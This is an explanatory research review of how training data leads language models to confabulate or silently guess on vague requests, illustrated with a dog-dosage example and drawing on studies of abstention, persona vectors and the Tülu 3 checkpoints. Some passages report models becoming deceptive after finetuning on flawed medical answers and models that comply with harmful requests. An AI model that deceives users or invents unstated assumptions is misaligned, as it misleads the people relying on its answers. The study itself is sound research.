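Before the reinforcement learning began, Kang and colleagues had finetuned the models to abstain on about half of the MMLU questions and 40% of the TriviaQA questions. Rewards may not produce clarifying questions without similar finetuning, because reinforcement learning strengthens responses that the model already produces at least occasionally, and the models in the previous section hardly ever asked.

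Reward models, whose predictions serve as the reward, behaved the same way. When the unfamiliar examples in their training data were all correct, they gave high scores to unfamiliar responses whether or not they were true. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a "conservative" reward model whose unfamiliar examples mostly had low scores, and used it to train a model that writes biographies and plot summaries. A model with only supervised finetuning described *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show by Jim Henson, as being about "a small, yellow, furry dog" owned by a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model described it as a series of short films featuring puppets. Overall, this training produced at least as many true statements as supervised finetuning and far fewer false ones.

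### From an unknown answer to an unknown weight

The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical training set that contains the dog owner's question about the 5 mg/kg prescription three times, with the answers "20 mg", "50 mg" and "150 mg". The people who wrote the answers knew they were dosing three different dogs, weighing 4, 10 and 30 kg, so each answer is correct. But nobody copied the weights into the prompts, so the prompts are identical.

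The total loss on these examples is −log P(20 mg) − log P(50 mg) − log P(150 mg), which is lowest when the product of the three probabilities is highest. Since they can't add up to more than 1, the product is highest when each is a third, which gives 1/27. (A half and two quarters give 1/32.) The average loss is then ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and further training can't reduce it, because the model can't memorise which answer belongs to which of three identical prompts. In this respect, the derivation fits ambiguous requests better than unfamiliar facts, which a model can eventually memorise.

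A model that has learned this perfectly picks one of the three doses at random. It doesn't give the average of 73 mg or ask for the weight, because no example does either. If the dog weighs 4 kg, there is a one in three chance that the owner reads "150 mg", seven and a half times the prescribed dose. The model learns to assume a weight without saying so if the examples contain only the dose, and to make up a weight and state it as fact if they read "She weighs 10 kg, so give her 50 mg".

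Now suppose that the reply in all three examples is "How much does she weigh?" This question is easier to learn than the doses because it is the same for every dog, so the model can predict it perfectly and the loss can fall to zero. If the dataset contains both kinds of reply, the model learns to produce them in the same proportions. When one example in four asks for the weight and the others give doses, the model asks a quarter of the time.

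The lesson of the random labels also applies here. The training data must pair the clarifying question only with requests that leave out the weight, so it also needs requests that include the weight, such as "My 10 kg dog was prescribed 5mg/kg", answered with "50 mg".

All of this is an inference from Kang and colleagues' results. They varied how familiar the questions were, not how ambiguous, and never used a clarifying question as a target.

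### Does the inference hold?

The main reason to believe it is that the loss depends only on whether the model can predict the target, and it makes no difference whether the obstacle is a fact the model never learned or a weight the owner left out. Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had already made the argument for missing information. Gao considers a model that learns by imitating a person who knows more than it does. The person seldom needs to ask anything, so the model learns to ask just as seldom, and it fills the gap by guessing the missing information and acting as confidently as if it had seen it. In symbols,

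P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h),

where x is the response and h the hidden information. Sampling a response from the left side gives the same result as drawing a value of h at random and then responding as if it were true. For the dog, h is the weight.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that the guess can then mislead the model further. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that imitates the expert without this knowledge has to choose at random, but in all the demonstrations the opened box contained the prize. So once the model has chosen, it predicts a prize with certainty, when the true chance is one half. It treats its own choice as evidence about where the prize is. Similarly, a model that has told the owner "50 mg" might then calculate the dose of a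 second drug as if the dog weighed 10 kg.

The main reason for doubt is that a prompt can show that a detail is missing, but not that the model lacks knowledge. Anyone who reads the owner's request can see that it leaves out the weight, and the probes described in the previous section suggest that models detect such omissions too. A model could therefore learn from the dosage examples to guess whenever a dosage question lacks a weight, without becoming more likely to invent a chemist's birthplace. The guessing would spread to questions like that only if the model treated missing details and missing knowledge as the same kind of situation, and Kang and colleagues' experiments don't test whether models do.

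Visibility matters less when the ambiguity depends on knowledge, as in the question about the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The example answer "Sterling Holloway" is unfamiliar to a model that knows only the 2016 film, so Kang and colleagues' account should apply directly.

Real data is also less extreme than the dosage examples. Most people who answer "Who played Annie?" probably have the same one or two films in mind, and a model can learn to favour those. It would still assume a film without saying so, but the assumption would be well informed. Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem also shrinks when the input reveals the hidden fact, as it would if the owner had attached the vet's notes.

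### Schulman's argument about imitation

A 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularized the idea that correct answers can teach a model to make things up. According to The Decoder, Schulman compared a pretrained model to a graph of facts and finetuning to learning a function that reads answers off it. Finetuning on "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to report a fact it learned in pretraining. But if the answer is the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and that film wasn't in the pretraining data, finetuning teaches the model to answer without having learned the fact.

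The people who write the examples usually can't tell which facts a model has learned. Schulman thought the problem would be just as serious when a stronger model writes the examples, and predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate more as a result.

Goldberg (2023) gave this argument in more detail in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. A model trained on an answer it doesn't know may memorise the question and answer, which Goldberg considered harmless but not very useful, or it may generalise and learn to make up answers. Goldberg concluded that developers have to use reinforcement learning, because they can't know what a model knows. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that conclusion is too strong. They estimated what the model knew by sampling its answers, then used supervised finetuning to teach it to abstain on roughly the right questions. This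 approach is much harder to apply to long answers, which mix familiar and unfamiliar facts.

One of Goldberg's readers objected that in OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT, the models with only supervised finetuning hallucinated less than both the pretrained models and those trained further with reinforcement learning. But those tests counted invented information in tasks such as summarising, where the facts are in the prompt. Goldberg's argument concerns questions that a model has to answer from memory, so the InstructGPT figures don't contradict it. The reader still had reason to doubt the argument, because in 2023 there was little experimental evidence for it.

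### New facts and forgotten facts

Memorising turned out to be harmful. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) finetuned Google's PaLM 2-S on question-and-answer pairs about facts such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. Before finetuning, they sampled 170 answers to each question and called a fact unknown only if all 170 were wrong, a much stricter test than Kang and colleagues'. They then varied the share of unknown facts in a training set of fixed size.

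The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After fifty passes, the model had memorised everything but had become worse at facts it knew before. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on the facts the model had known best fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% at the end.

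Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear model of accuracy, in per cent:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned so far, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half of the training set is unknown facts, memorising all of them lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of facts that were absent from the training set. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for Schulman's idea that the model learns a general habit of giving answers that are not based on its knowledge.

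That explanation is incomplete, because the model answered every question both at the peak and at the end, so a growing willingness to answer can't be why it got more wrong. Either the training had damaged the model's knowledge or the model had stopped using it. Gekhman and colleagues also tested only one model. They use "hallucination" for wrong answers to questions the pretrained model could answer, whereas Kang and colleagues looked mainly at questions it couldn't.

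Later studies reproduced the decline but explained it differently. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, and taught some of these facts to small Qwen and Llama models before finetuning. When all the finetuning examples about one attribute were new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. A few new facts did little damage when mixed with known facts of the same type, but serious damage when they were the only examples of their type. The model also paid less attention to the person's name in the question, and a small amount of known data at the end of training largely restored that attention. If something similar happens with ambiguous requests, a dataset in which every dosage question lacks a weight would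 do more harm than one that also includes complete dosage questions, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested Schulman's explanation directly. They first repeated the earlier experiment on newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Accuracy on known facts fell by about 15 percentage points when half the training facts were unknown, but stayed stable when all were known. They then taught models which countries invented places were in. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

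After training on a million places with realistic names, the model's accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points, but after training on a million places named with codes, it had fallen by at most 4. Both kinds of place were equally unknown to the model, so a general habit of making things up should have lowered accuracy equally. With 10,000 places, the drop grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names came to resemble real ones more closely inside the model. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mostly overwrite old facts about similar names. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make a model say that Milan is in Greece too.

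This convincingly corrects the usual reading of Gekhman and colleagues' results, although a model could conceivably learn to make up answers only for names that look like codes. It doesn't overturn Kang and colleagues' findings, because Kaplan and colleagues measured what happened to facts the models had already learned, not how the models answered questions about unfamiliar things. Overwriting also can't explain why a model would answer B and C on hard exam questions.

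A finetuned model's guess may not be completely blind. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, found that when finetuned models wrote something false, the wrong words had often come from training examples about similar subjects. This happened more when finetuning changed all of a model's weights than when it used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Kang and colleagues used LoRA in all their experiments. A fully finetuned model might give the dog's owner the dose from the training example most like the request, so the answer would depend on the dog's name or breed but still not on its weight.

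## Chat logs with vague requests: the persona vector experiments

Kang and colleagues' models learned their blind guess from clear exam and trivia questions. The most direct evidence about vague requests comes from work on persona vectors, which are patterns in a model's activations that accompany traits such as flattery or making things up. Anthropic's research summary *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how researchers used these patterns to search real chat logs for samples that would give a model bad traits. They noticed that "samples in which a model responds to underspecified queries promote hallucination".

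If that is right, ordinary chat data can teach a model to make things up even when none of the answers looks wrong. How much to trust this claim depends on how the researchers found the samples and what they compared.

### Extracting a direction for hallucination

The method starts from the name of a trait and a short description. A language model writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The researchers run the target model on both, record its activations in one layer, and subtract the averages:

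v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

The result, v, is the persona vector. It has one number for each activation in the layer, so it can be treated as a direction.

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) applied the recipe to a small Llama model. For each trait, Claude Haiku wrote five pairs of opposing instructions and 40 questions, which gave 400 replies. GPT-4.1-mini rated each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait. Karny and colleagues kept only the replies that followed the instructions, then averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply and over all replies in each group.

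Researchers can check a vector by adding it to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering. When Anthropic's researchers added the hallucination vector, the model started to make up information. The vector therefore affects behaviour, but it may also reflect traits other than invention. For example, suppose a layer has two activations, one that rises with invention and one that rises with length. If invented replies average (3, 2) and truthful ones average (1, 1), the vector v is the difference, (2, 1), and a long reply scores higher than a short one even if both are true.

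Using the same questions for both groups removes differences in topic, but the replies can still differ in length or tone. The made-up replies also come from a model told to make things up, while a model that hallucinates in ordinary use has no such instruction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that different ways of eliciting a trait emphasise different aspects of it.

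Hallucination was the hardest of the eight traits that Karny and colleagues tried to capture. They had Claude Haiku write system prompts to elicit each trait at levels from 1 to 5, then checked how well the vectors recovered the levels. The level explained 73% to 90% of the variance in the scores for empathy, toxicity and three other traits, but 34% for hallucination. They suggest hallucination is difficult to elicit consistently.

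### Scoring a sample before training

To predict what a training sample will do, the researchers compare its response with the one the model would have written itself. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, state the formula for this score, the projection difference:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here x is the request, y is the response in the training data, y′ is the model's own response, and a is the activation for each response. If the training response measures 2.5 along the hallucination direction and the model's own response measures 0.5, the score is 2. If both measure 2.5, the score is 0, no matter how bad the training response is.

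This matters for vague requests because models already guess. Anthropic's researchers used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that hardly ever asked for clarification in Su and Cardie's tests. A logged reply that names one actress for "Who played Annie?" would probably score near zero, because Qwen would have named one too. Vague samples presumably scored high when the model would have been more careful than the logged reply, for example when a user asked for a summary of an article but forgot to attach it.

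A sample with a score near zero can still be harmful, because training on it may make a model continue guessing when it would otherwise have learned from other samples to ask.

Kowal and colleagues also show what the score leaves out. They start from influence functions, which estimate how giving one training example more weight would change a chosen behaviour. In simplified form, the influence on the trait is

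vᵀ M g,

where g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations, and M describes how a change learned from the training request carries over to a test request. Replacing M with the identity matrix leaves vᵀ g, and treating g as proportional to the difference between the two activations gives the projection difference. The test request appears only in M, so the score is the same whatever users later ask.

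The shortcut took 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for influence functions. In Kowal and colleagues' tests, it worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice, but was less reliable when the data was mistaken solutions to maths problems. The tests covered malice and sycophancy but not hallucination. A sample about a dog's medicine may be a poor guide to how the model will answer questions about films.

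### The test on real conversations

Anthropic's researchers applied the score to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations between people and language models. They finetuned separate models on samples with high scores for a trait, samples with low scores and random samples, then measured the trait in each model. Models finetuned on high-scoring samples showed more of the trait than those finetuned on random samples, and models finetuned on low-scoring samples typically showed less. Anthropic's summary gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

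The researchers also repeated the test after using a language model to remove the samples that openly displayed the trait, and the pattern held. Obvious fabrications therefore can't be the whole cause. But the filter could remove only what it detected, and it could easily have missed an unstated assumption, as in "Give her 100 mg". It could also have missed an invented date for an obscure event, an error that has nothing to do with vagueness.

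These experiments are good evidence that the score identifies samples that change a model, because the researchers trained models on the samples and measured the result. The remark about underspecified queries is less well supported, because Anthropic presents it as something the researchers noticed among the samples and doesn't describe comparing vague queries with clear ones.

High-scoring and random samples can differ in many ways besides vagueness. They may come from different models, cover different topics, or have longer and more confident replies. Even if vague requests are common among the high-scoring samples, some other feature may cause the hallucination. One test would be to replace only the vague samples in the high-scoring set with equally high-scoring clear ones and train again. If vagueness matters beyond what the score already captures, hallucination should fall.

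### What the hallucination score measures

*Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, by the same group, measures hallucination by having the model answer 20 questions ten times each. GPT-4.1-mini rates each of the 200 answers from 0 to 100, and the model's score is the average. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores about 20 before finetuning.

An average of 20 could mean that 40 answers are complete inventions and the rest are flawless, or that every answer is slightly doubtful. A user would find those two models very different. The score also depends on how the judge defines hallucination. A judge that penalises any answer that doesn't admit uncertainty will count silent assumptions and lucky guesses as well as confabulation, while one that penalises only statements it can identify as false will miss inventions about obscure subjects. The score is a reasonable way to compare copies of one model,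 but a rise in it doesn't show which kind of answer has become more common.

In an experiment described on the same page, the researchers finetuned Qwen on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. Accuracy on those facts rose from about 6% to 93%, and the hallucination score rose too. They had predicted the higher hallucination score by an argument much like Schulman's, but Kaplan and colleagues' finding that new facts overwrite old ones might also explain some of the increase.

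The researchers then added the hallucination vector to the model's activations during finetuning and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already shifts the activations in that direction, finetuning changes the weights less to produce the same shift. The hallucination score fell back to about 20, while accuracy on the new facts stayed at 79%. This may be because the finetuning had taught a general habit of making things up, or the treatment may simply suppress invented answers whatever their cause. The same treatment reduced the score to about zero when the training data was correct medical answers, which hadn't raised hallucination, and this fits the second explanation better.

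### Missing details and missing knowledge

Kang and colleagues' experiments left open whether a model treats a missing detail like a fact it doesn't know. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of this in the activations of Qwen3-4B. They wrote pairs of nearly identical questions, such as "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" with and without "2006". The difference between the average activations for the ambiguous and clear versions gave them a direction for ambiguity. They built a second direction from questions about real and made-up things, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote a novel that doesn't exist, and a third from harmful and harmless requests.

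Steering with any of the three directions changed how often the model abstained, both on the matching questions and on the other two kinds, so the directions have something in common. Because the direction for harmful requests shares it, the common part may be a general readiness to decline rather than a sense that information is missing.

If training on confident answers to vague requests weakens a model's general readiness to decline, the model should also decline less often, and guess more, when it doesn't know a fact. This mechanism is plausible but untested, because Itai and colleagues steered a finished model and didn't train one on such answers.

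In their experiment, persona vectors built from closely matched questions had consistently larger effects than those built from separately collected sets, which suggests that loose comparisons pick up irrelevant differences.

### From selected samples to ordinary training data

Training only on the worst samples in a chat log is artificial. An ordinary dataset contains a few of them among thousands of harmless ones, and training on it may have a much weaker effect.

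In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested this for seven behaviours of OLMo 3, an open model, including political lean, bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored 25,000 finetuning examples with several methods, removed the 10% or 25% that seemed most responsible for a behaviour, and trained again. Except for refusals, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording close to "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model use the phrase less often.

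The data-filtering methods did work when the bad data had a clear source. In one experiment, a model trained on 6,000 samples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary samples gave harmful answers in 18.7% of tests. Removing the 6,000 samples that a probe ranked worst reduced this to 2.7%, while removing samples at random reduced it to 13.9%.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of the seven behaviours before finetuning, as part of a general assistant character, and that almost any chat data brings them out. That fits the finding in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that persona vectors appear within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining. Rosser and Lee didn't test hallucination. If the same is true of hallucination, training only on vague samples could make a model hallucinate more, while removing them from a normal dataset would make little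 difference.

Small amounts of bad data can matter, though. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed wrong medical answers into ordinary instruction data. When these answers made up only 1% of the mix, the honesty score fell by 25% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8% for Llama 3.1 8B, relative to the original models. That score measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, which is different from confabulation. The medical answers were also plainly wrong, which is a much worse fault than picking one reading of a vague question.

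### Holding the requests fixed

In a clean test, researchers would finetune three copies of one model on the same vague requests, each with a different kind of response: a silent guess, an invented detail or a clarifying question. They would then count how often each copy asks questions or invents details when given new vague requests, and how often it gives wrong answers to clear questions that it can't answer. No published experiment of this kind seems to exist, but several come close.

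Some evidence comes from models that call tools, such as programs for booking flights. A tool often has required arguments, so researchers can tell exactly what a request leaves out. In *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 200 conversations in which the user hadn't given a required argument. Qwen3-8B asked for clarification at some point in 84% of them and GPT-5.4 in 44%, but Hammer-2.1-7B, a model specialised for tool calls, asked in only 0.5%. Models sometimes made up a value, such as "my_token". The benchmark's usual score often didn't reflect this, because the user supplied the missing value on the next turn and the model could recover.

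Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences to how developers trained the models, since size mattered much less. That is probably right, but the models differ in more than their finetuning data.

In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) finetuned two sizes of one base model on existing tool-calling datasets, then repeated the finetuning with new examples added. They made some of these examples by deleting the information for one required argument from a complete request and using a question about it as the target response. Others paired a request that the available tools couldn't fulfil with a reply that said so. The test measured which of four actions a model gave the highest probability: calling a tool, asking a question, saying that it couldn't answer, or answering directly.

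| Model size | Training data | Chose the right action | Called a tool when none was provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Existing datasets | 47.8% | 16% |
| 4B | With the new examples | 67.8% | 4.3% |
| 8B | Existing datasets | 49.1% | 19% |
| 8B | With the new examples | 68.2% | 7.0% |

The new examples clearly taught the models to choose better. But Ross and colleagues added new requests and new responses together, and taught asking and declining at the same time. They also didn't train a copy to guess on the same incomplete requests, so we can't tell from the results how much harm guessing would have done.

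Anthropic's researchers built medical datasets that come closer to varying only the responses, with one version containing correct answers and others containing subtle or severe mistakes. When Hu and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on each version, the rate of deceptive replies was 22% with correct answers, 29% with subtle mistakes and 34% with severe ones. However, the flawed answers in these datasets get medical questions wrong, rather than choosing one interpretation of a request without saying so.

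The best precedent for an experiment that keeps requests fixed comes from preference data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, traced why OLMo 2 began complying with some harmful requests during DPO. The researchers used activations to rank the 378,000 training pairs by their estimated responsibility for the change. They then swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the top 30,000 and repeated the training. Harmful compliance fell by 78%, compared with 63% when they deleted those pairs. The swap changed only which response was preferred and kept the requests and the wording of both responses the same. Making the same swap in pairs where one response guesses and the other asks would show whether preferring the guess makes a model confabulate.

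## What instruction data contains, and what the Tülu 3 checkpoints show

Besides chat logs, developers finetune models on responses written by paid workers or by another model. In two influential early datasets, when a request left out a necessary detail, the writer usually answered it anyway.

### How OpenAI's contractors handled unclear requests

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on example responses written by about 40 contractors and on their rankings of the model's outputs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked the contractors to try to infer what the user wanted, and to skip requests whose task was very unclear. Slightly vague requests therefore tended to get a guess, while very vague ones were left out of the data. Neither instruction called for clarifying questions, though contractors could still have written them.

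The guesses could easily be wrong. Many of the requests came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors couldn't see what the customers were using the model for.

The contractors graded the finished models using stricter instructions, which listed "asking for clarification" as helpful behaviour when a request is too confusing. The instructions also warned against assuming extra context. For example, a model asked to write a polite reply to an email shouldn't add "I can't make it this time, but am free next weekend". But the instructions also listed answering the question users "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it" as helpful, which encourages guessing.

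OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but in the final evaluations truthfulness came before helpfulness for most tasks. A reply with an invented excuse might have won a comparison during training and lost one in the evaluation.

In the reinforcement learning stage, each exchange lasted one turn, in which the model responded to a request and a reward model scored the response. Nobody replied to clarifying questions, so the model got no credit for a better answer that might have followed.

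### Summaries of articles that the model never read

In 2023, Stanford researchers had a model write the examples instead, for less than $500. According to Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), they started with 175 human-written instructions and responses and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a later model in the InstructGPT line, produce 52,000 more in the same style. They used these to finetune Meta's LLaMA models.

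text-davinci-003 wrote both sides of each example, and it often set itself tasks that it couldn't do. Gene Ruebsamen, a software engineer, started a project to clean the data eight days after the release, according to the project listing in Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned* puts hallucinations first among the faults. Many instructions referred to material on the internet, which "just caused GPT3 to hallucinate an answer". In the card's example, the instruction asks for a 200-word summary of an article and supplies only a link to the BBC's website. The response describes protests in Belarus against Alexander Lukashenko.

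This is confabulation in the training data itself. A model finetuned on it can't predict from the digits in a link that the article is about Belarus, so if Kang and colleagues are right, it should learn to respond to links with a plausible news story. A request to paste the article's text would have been a better target.

### Training with the source hidden

The choice of instruction data affects how often a model says false things. In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) finetuned copies of LLaMA 7B on 40,000 examples from each of three datasets and used GPT-4 to check the facts in the models' answers to difficult questions. Averaged over five subject areas, 23% of the statements in a typical answer were false after training on ShareGPT, a collection of everyday conversations with ChatGPT, compared with 28% for Self-Instruct, made by the method that Alpaca adapted, and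 29% for FLAN, a compilation of older language-processing tasks. But the datasets also differ in topic, length and style, so the comparison can't show how much harm the missing inputs did.

*Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the missing information. It trained two copies of a model on the same 29,000 instructions and responses. Many of the responses drew on a passage of text, and only one copy saw the passages. It is as if one copy saw the dog's weight before learning the dose and the other didn't.

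They then tested both copies on 11 sets of questions, supplying a relevant passage with each question. Across three base models, the copies trained with passages scored 5.5 percentage points higher on average. The difference was largest on questions designed to expose models that ignore the passage, where Llama 2's score rose from 54.1% to 75.1%. The copies trained without passages had apparently learned to rely on memory even when they were given a passage.

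Part of the gain may come from practice, since only one copy was trained on passages laid out as they were in the test. The test always supplied a passage, so it can't show which copy would be more likely to ask for a missing one.

### The questions in AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues used AbstentionBench to see what whole stages of training do. It draws on 20 datasets and contains over 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain, along with ordinary questions it should answer. They sorted the questions into six scenarios.

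| Scenario | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows the answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | What is the latest season's audience score? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | Who is the most innovative living inventor? |
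| Underspecified context | The material supplied lacks a needed detail | A counselor advises Betty and James. Who wants to major in STEM? |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user means | When is the last time we missed the NCAA tournament? |

Underspecified intent is the scenario closest to an ambiguous request. The basketball fan knows which team "we" refers to, so a clarifying question would solve the problem. The question about Betty and James is clear, but the story doesn't contain the answer, and the user may not know it either. The dog owner's request probably belongs with underspecified context.

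Some of the datasets have several parts, so there are 30 sets of questions in all. Twelve test underspecified context and only three test underspecified intent. The twelve include questions about a passage that doesn't answer them, medical questions without the patient's details, and maths problems from which Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model, judged whether each response was an abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample of responses from GPT-4o and a larger Llama model. GPT-4o was only slightly better as a judge, at 89%. Random errors would tend to shrink the differences between models, not create them. But some errors may not be random, because the judge's prompt included the label for whether the model being judged ought to abstain, and this may have influenced borderline decisions.

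### What changed at each stage

Most developers release only a finished model. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) also released the training data and intermediate versions, or checkpoints, of a family of models they built from Llama 3.1. Kirichenko and colleagues ran AbstentionBench on the checkpoints at two sizes. In the table, "Abstained" is the percentage of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained, averaged over the datasets, and "Accurate" is the percentage of the other questions that it answered correctly.

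| Checkpoint | 8B: abstained | 8B: accurate | 70B: abstained | 70B: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 44 | 42 | 49 | 50 |
| After SFT | 43 | 65 | 57 | 70 |
| After DPO | 53 | 74 | 67 | 79 |
| After RLVR | 51 | 75 | 66 | 79 |

Overall, the finished models abstained more often than the base models. In most scenarios, abstention rose through both SFT and DPO. The exception was underspecified context, where it dropped sharply during SFT and finished below the base model's level. That drop probably explains why the smaller model's average hardly changed during SFT, since many of the datasets test this scenario.

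RLVR lowered the smaller model's score by two points and the larger model's by one. Kirichenko and colleagues treat this drop as a warning about RLVR, and it prompted them to test reasoning models. But the drop is small compared with the ten points that each model gained from DPO, and with only one training run at each size, some of it could be chance.

The sharp drop during SFT is harder to dismiss, but it has more than one possible cause. A base model continues text instead of replying to it. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it continued with "What can you learn from socks?" and an imaginary dialogue. The judge might have counted some such rambling as abstention, and SFT would have removed it. But rambling should have raised the base model's score in every scenario, so it can't easily explain a drop in just one.

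Question format is a more serious alternative explanation. Six of the 12 sets for underspecified context are multiple-choice or true-or-false, while all three for underspecified intent are open-ended. SFT teaches a model to follow instructions, and a model that has learned to pick from a list of options may do so even when the question lacks a vital detail. Analyzing the open-ended and fixed-choice sets separately would help settle this.

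### A shortage of examples, or the wrong ones

Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the drop may be due to "a general lack of underspecified context prompts" in the SFT data. Ouyang and colleagues had similarly suspected that InstructGPT accepted the premise of the question about socks and offered several theories because its training set contained few questions with false premises. Neither group added the missing prompts and retrained, so both explanations are conjectures.

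Lambert and colleagues' list of their 939,344 SFT prompts makes the conjecture plausible.

| Kind of prompt | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 35.6% |
| Programming | 142,275 | 15.1% |
| General conversation | 116,872 | 12.4% |
| Safety and noncompliance | 110,983 | 11.8% |
| Knowledge and scientific text | 104,982 | 11.2% |
| Multilingual | 100,000 | 10.6% |
| Precise instructions | 29,980 | 3.2% |

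Half of the prompts concern mathematics or programming. GPT-4o wrote roughly 220,000 of the maths problems and then their solutions, so presumably nearly all were meant to be solvable. A model could learn from them that a maths problem always contains the information needed to solve it.

Most of the general conversations, however, come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, from which Lambert and colleagues used 100,000 with GPT-4. Real users send plenty of vague requests, and GPT-4 hardly ever asked for clarification in Su and Cardie's tests. The data may therefore contain many underspecified prompts paired with responses that guess what the user meant without saying so, though nobody seems to have counted them.

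The claim that confident answers to ambiguous requests teach models to guess depends on how common such requests are in the data. If they are scarce, the model must have learned to guess from clear requests that were rightly answered, and removing bad examples would achieve little. If they are common but paired with the wrong responses, the developers could rewrite those responses. The Tülu 3 checkpoints can't show which is true, because every checkpoint after the base model was trained on the same SFT data.

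The mix did include 10,983 prompts from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply comply with, such as questions with false presumptions or unknown answers. They made up 1.2% of the SFT prompts, and Lambert and colleagues used them again for DPO. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their results harder to interpret, because AbstentionBench also contains questions from CoCoNot.

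Underspecified context, the one scenario in which SFT sharply reduced abstention, is also the one with no close counterpart in CoCoNot. AbstentionBench's seven sets of CoCoNot questions cover every other scenario. CoCoNot does have underspecified questions, but they come from SituatedQA, a dataset of questions that leave out a place or a time, and AbstentionBench classes SituatedQA's geographical questions as underspecified intent. This pattern fits the idea of a shortage, and suggests that about 1% of the data may be enough to teach a model when to abstain on particular kinds of question. It also means that the gains in the other scenarios may partly reflect practice on similar questions.

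CoCoNot probably isn't the whole explanation, because Kirichenko and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta finetuned from the same base models with different data. At the larger size, underspecified context was again a weak point, as were subjective questions. At the smaller size, Meta's training generally increased abstention, but underspecified context remained harder than unknown answers or underspecified intent. Meta's 8B model abstained on 66% of the questions that called for it, compared with 51% for the finished Tülu 3 model of the same size. Post-training clearly makes a large difference, but these comparisons can't show which part of it is responsible. Since Lambert and colleagues released their data and code, other researchers could repeat the SFT stage without CoCoNot, or with underspecified-context examples added.

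### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models that their developers started from.

| Model | Abstained | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 66% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 46% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 71% | 75% |
| s1.1 32B | 43% | 80% |

Abstention fell by 20 points in one pair and 28 in the other. These average to the 24% drop that Kirichenko and colleagues report, so their figure is in percentage points. The models abstained about a third less often than at the start, while their accuracy rose by three to five points.

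DeepSeek made its model by distillation, finetuning Llama on responses from the larger R1 model, rather than by reinforcement learning. The drop in that pair is therefore evidence about the effect of training on example responses. If R1's reasoning nearly always ended in a definite answer, Llama would have learned to end its own reasoning in the same way.

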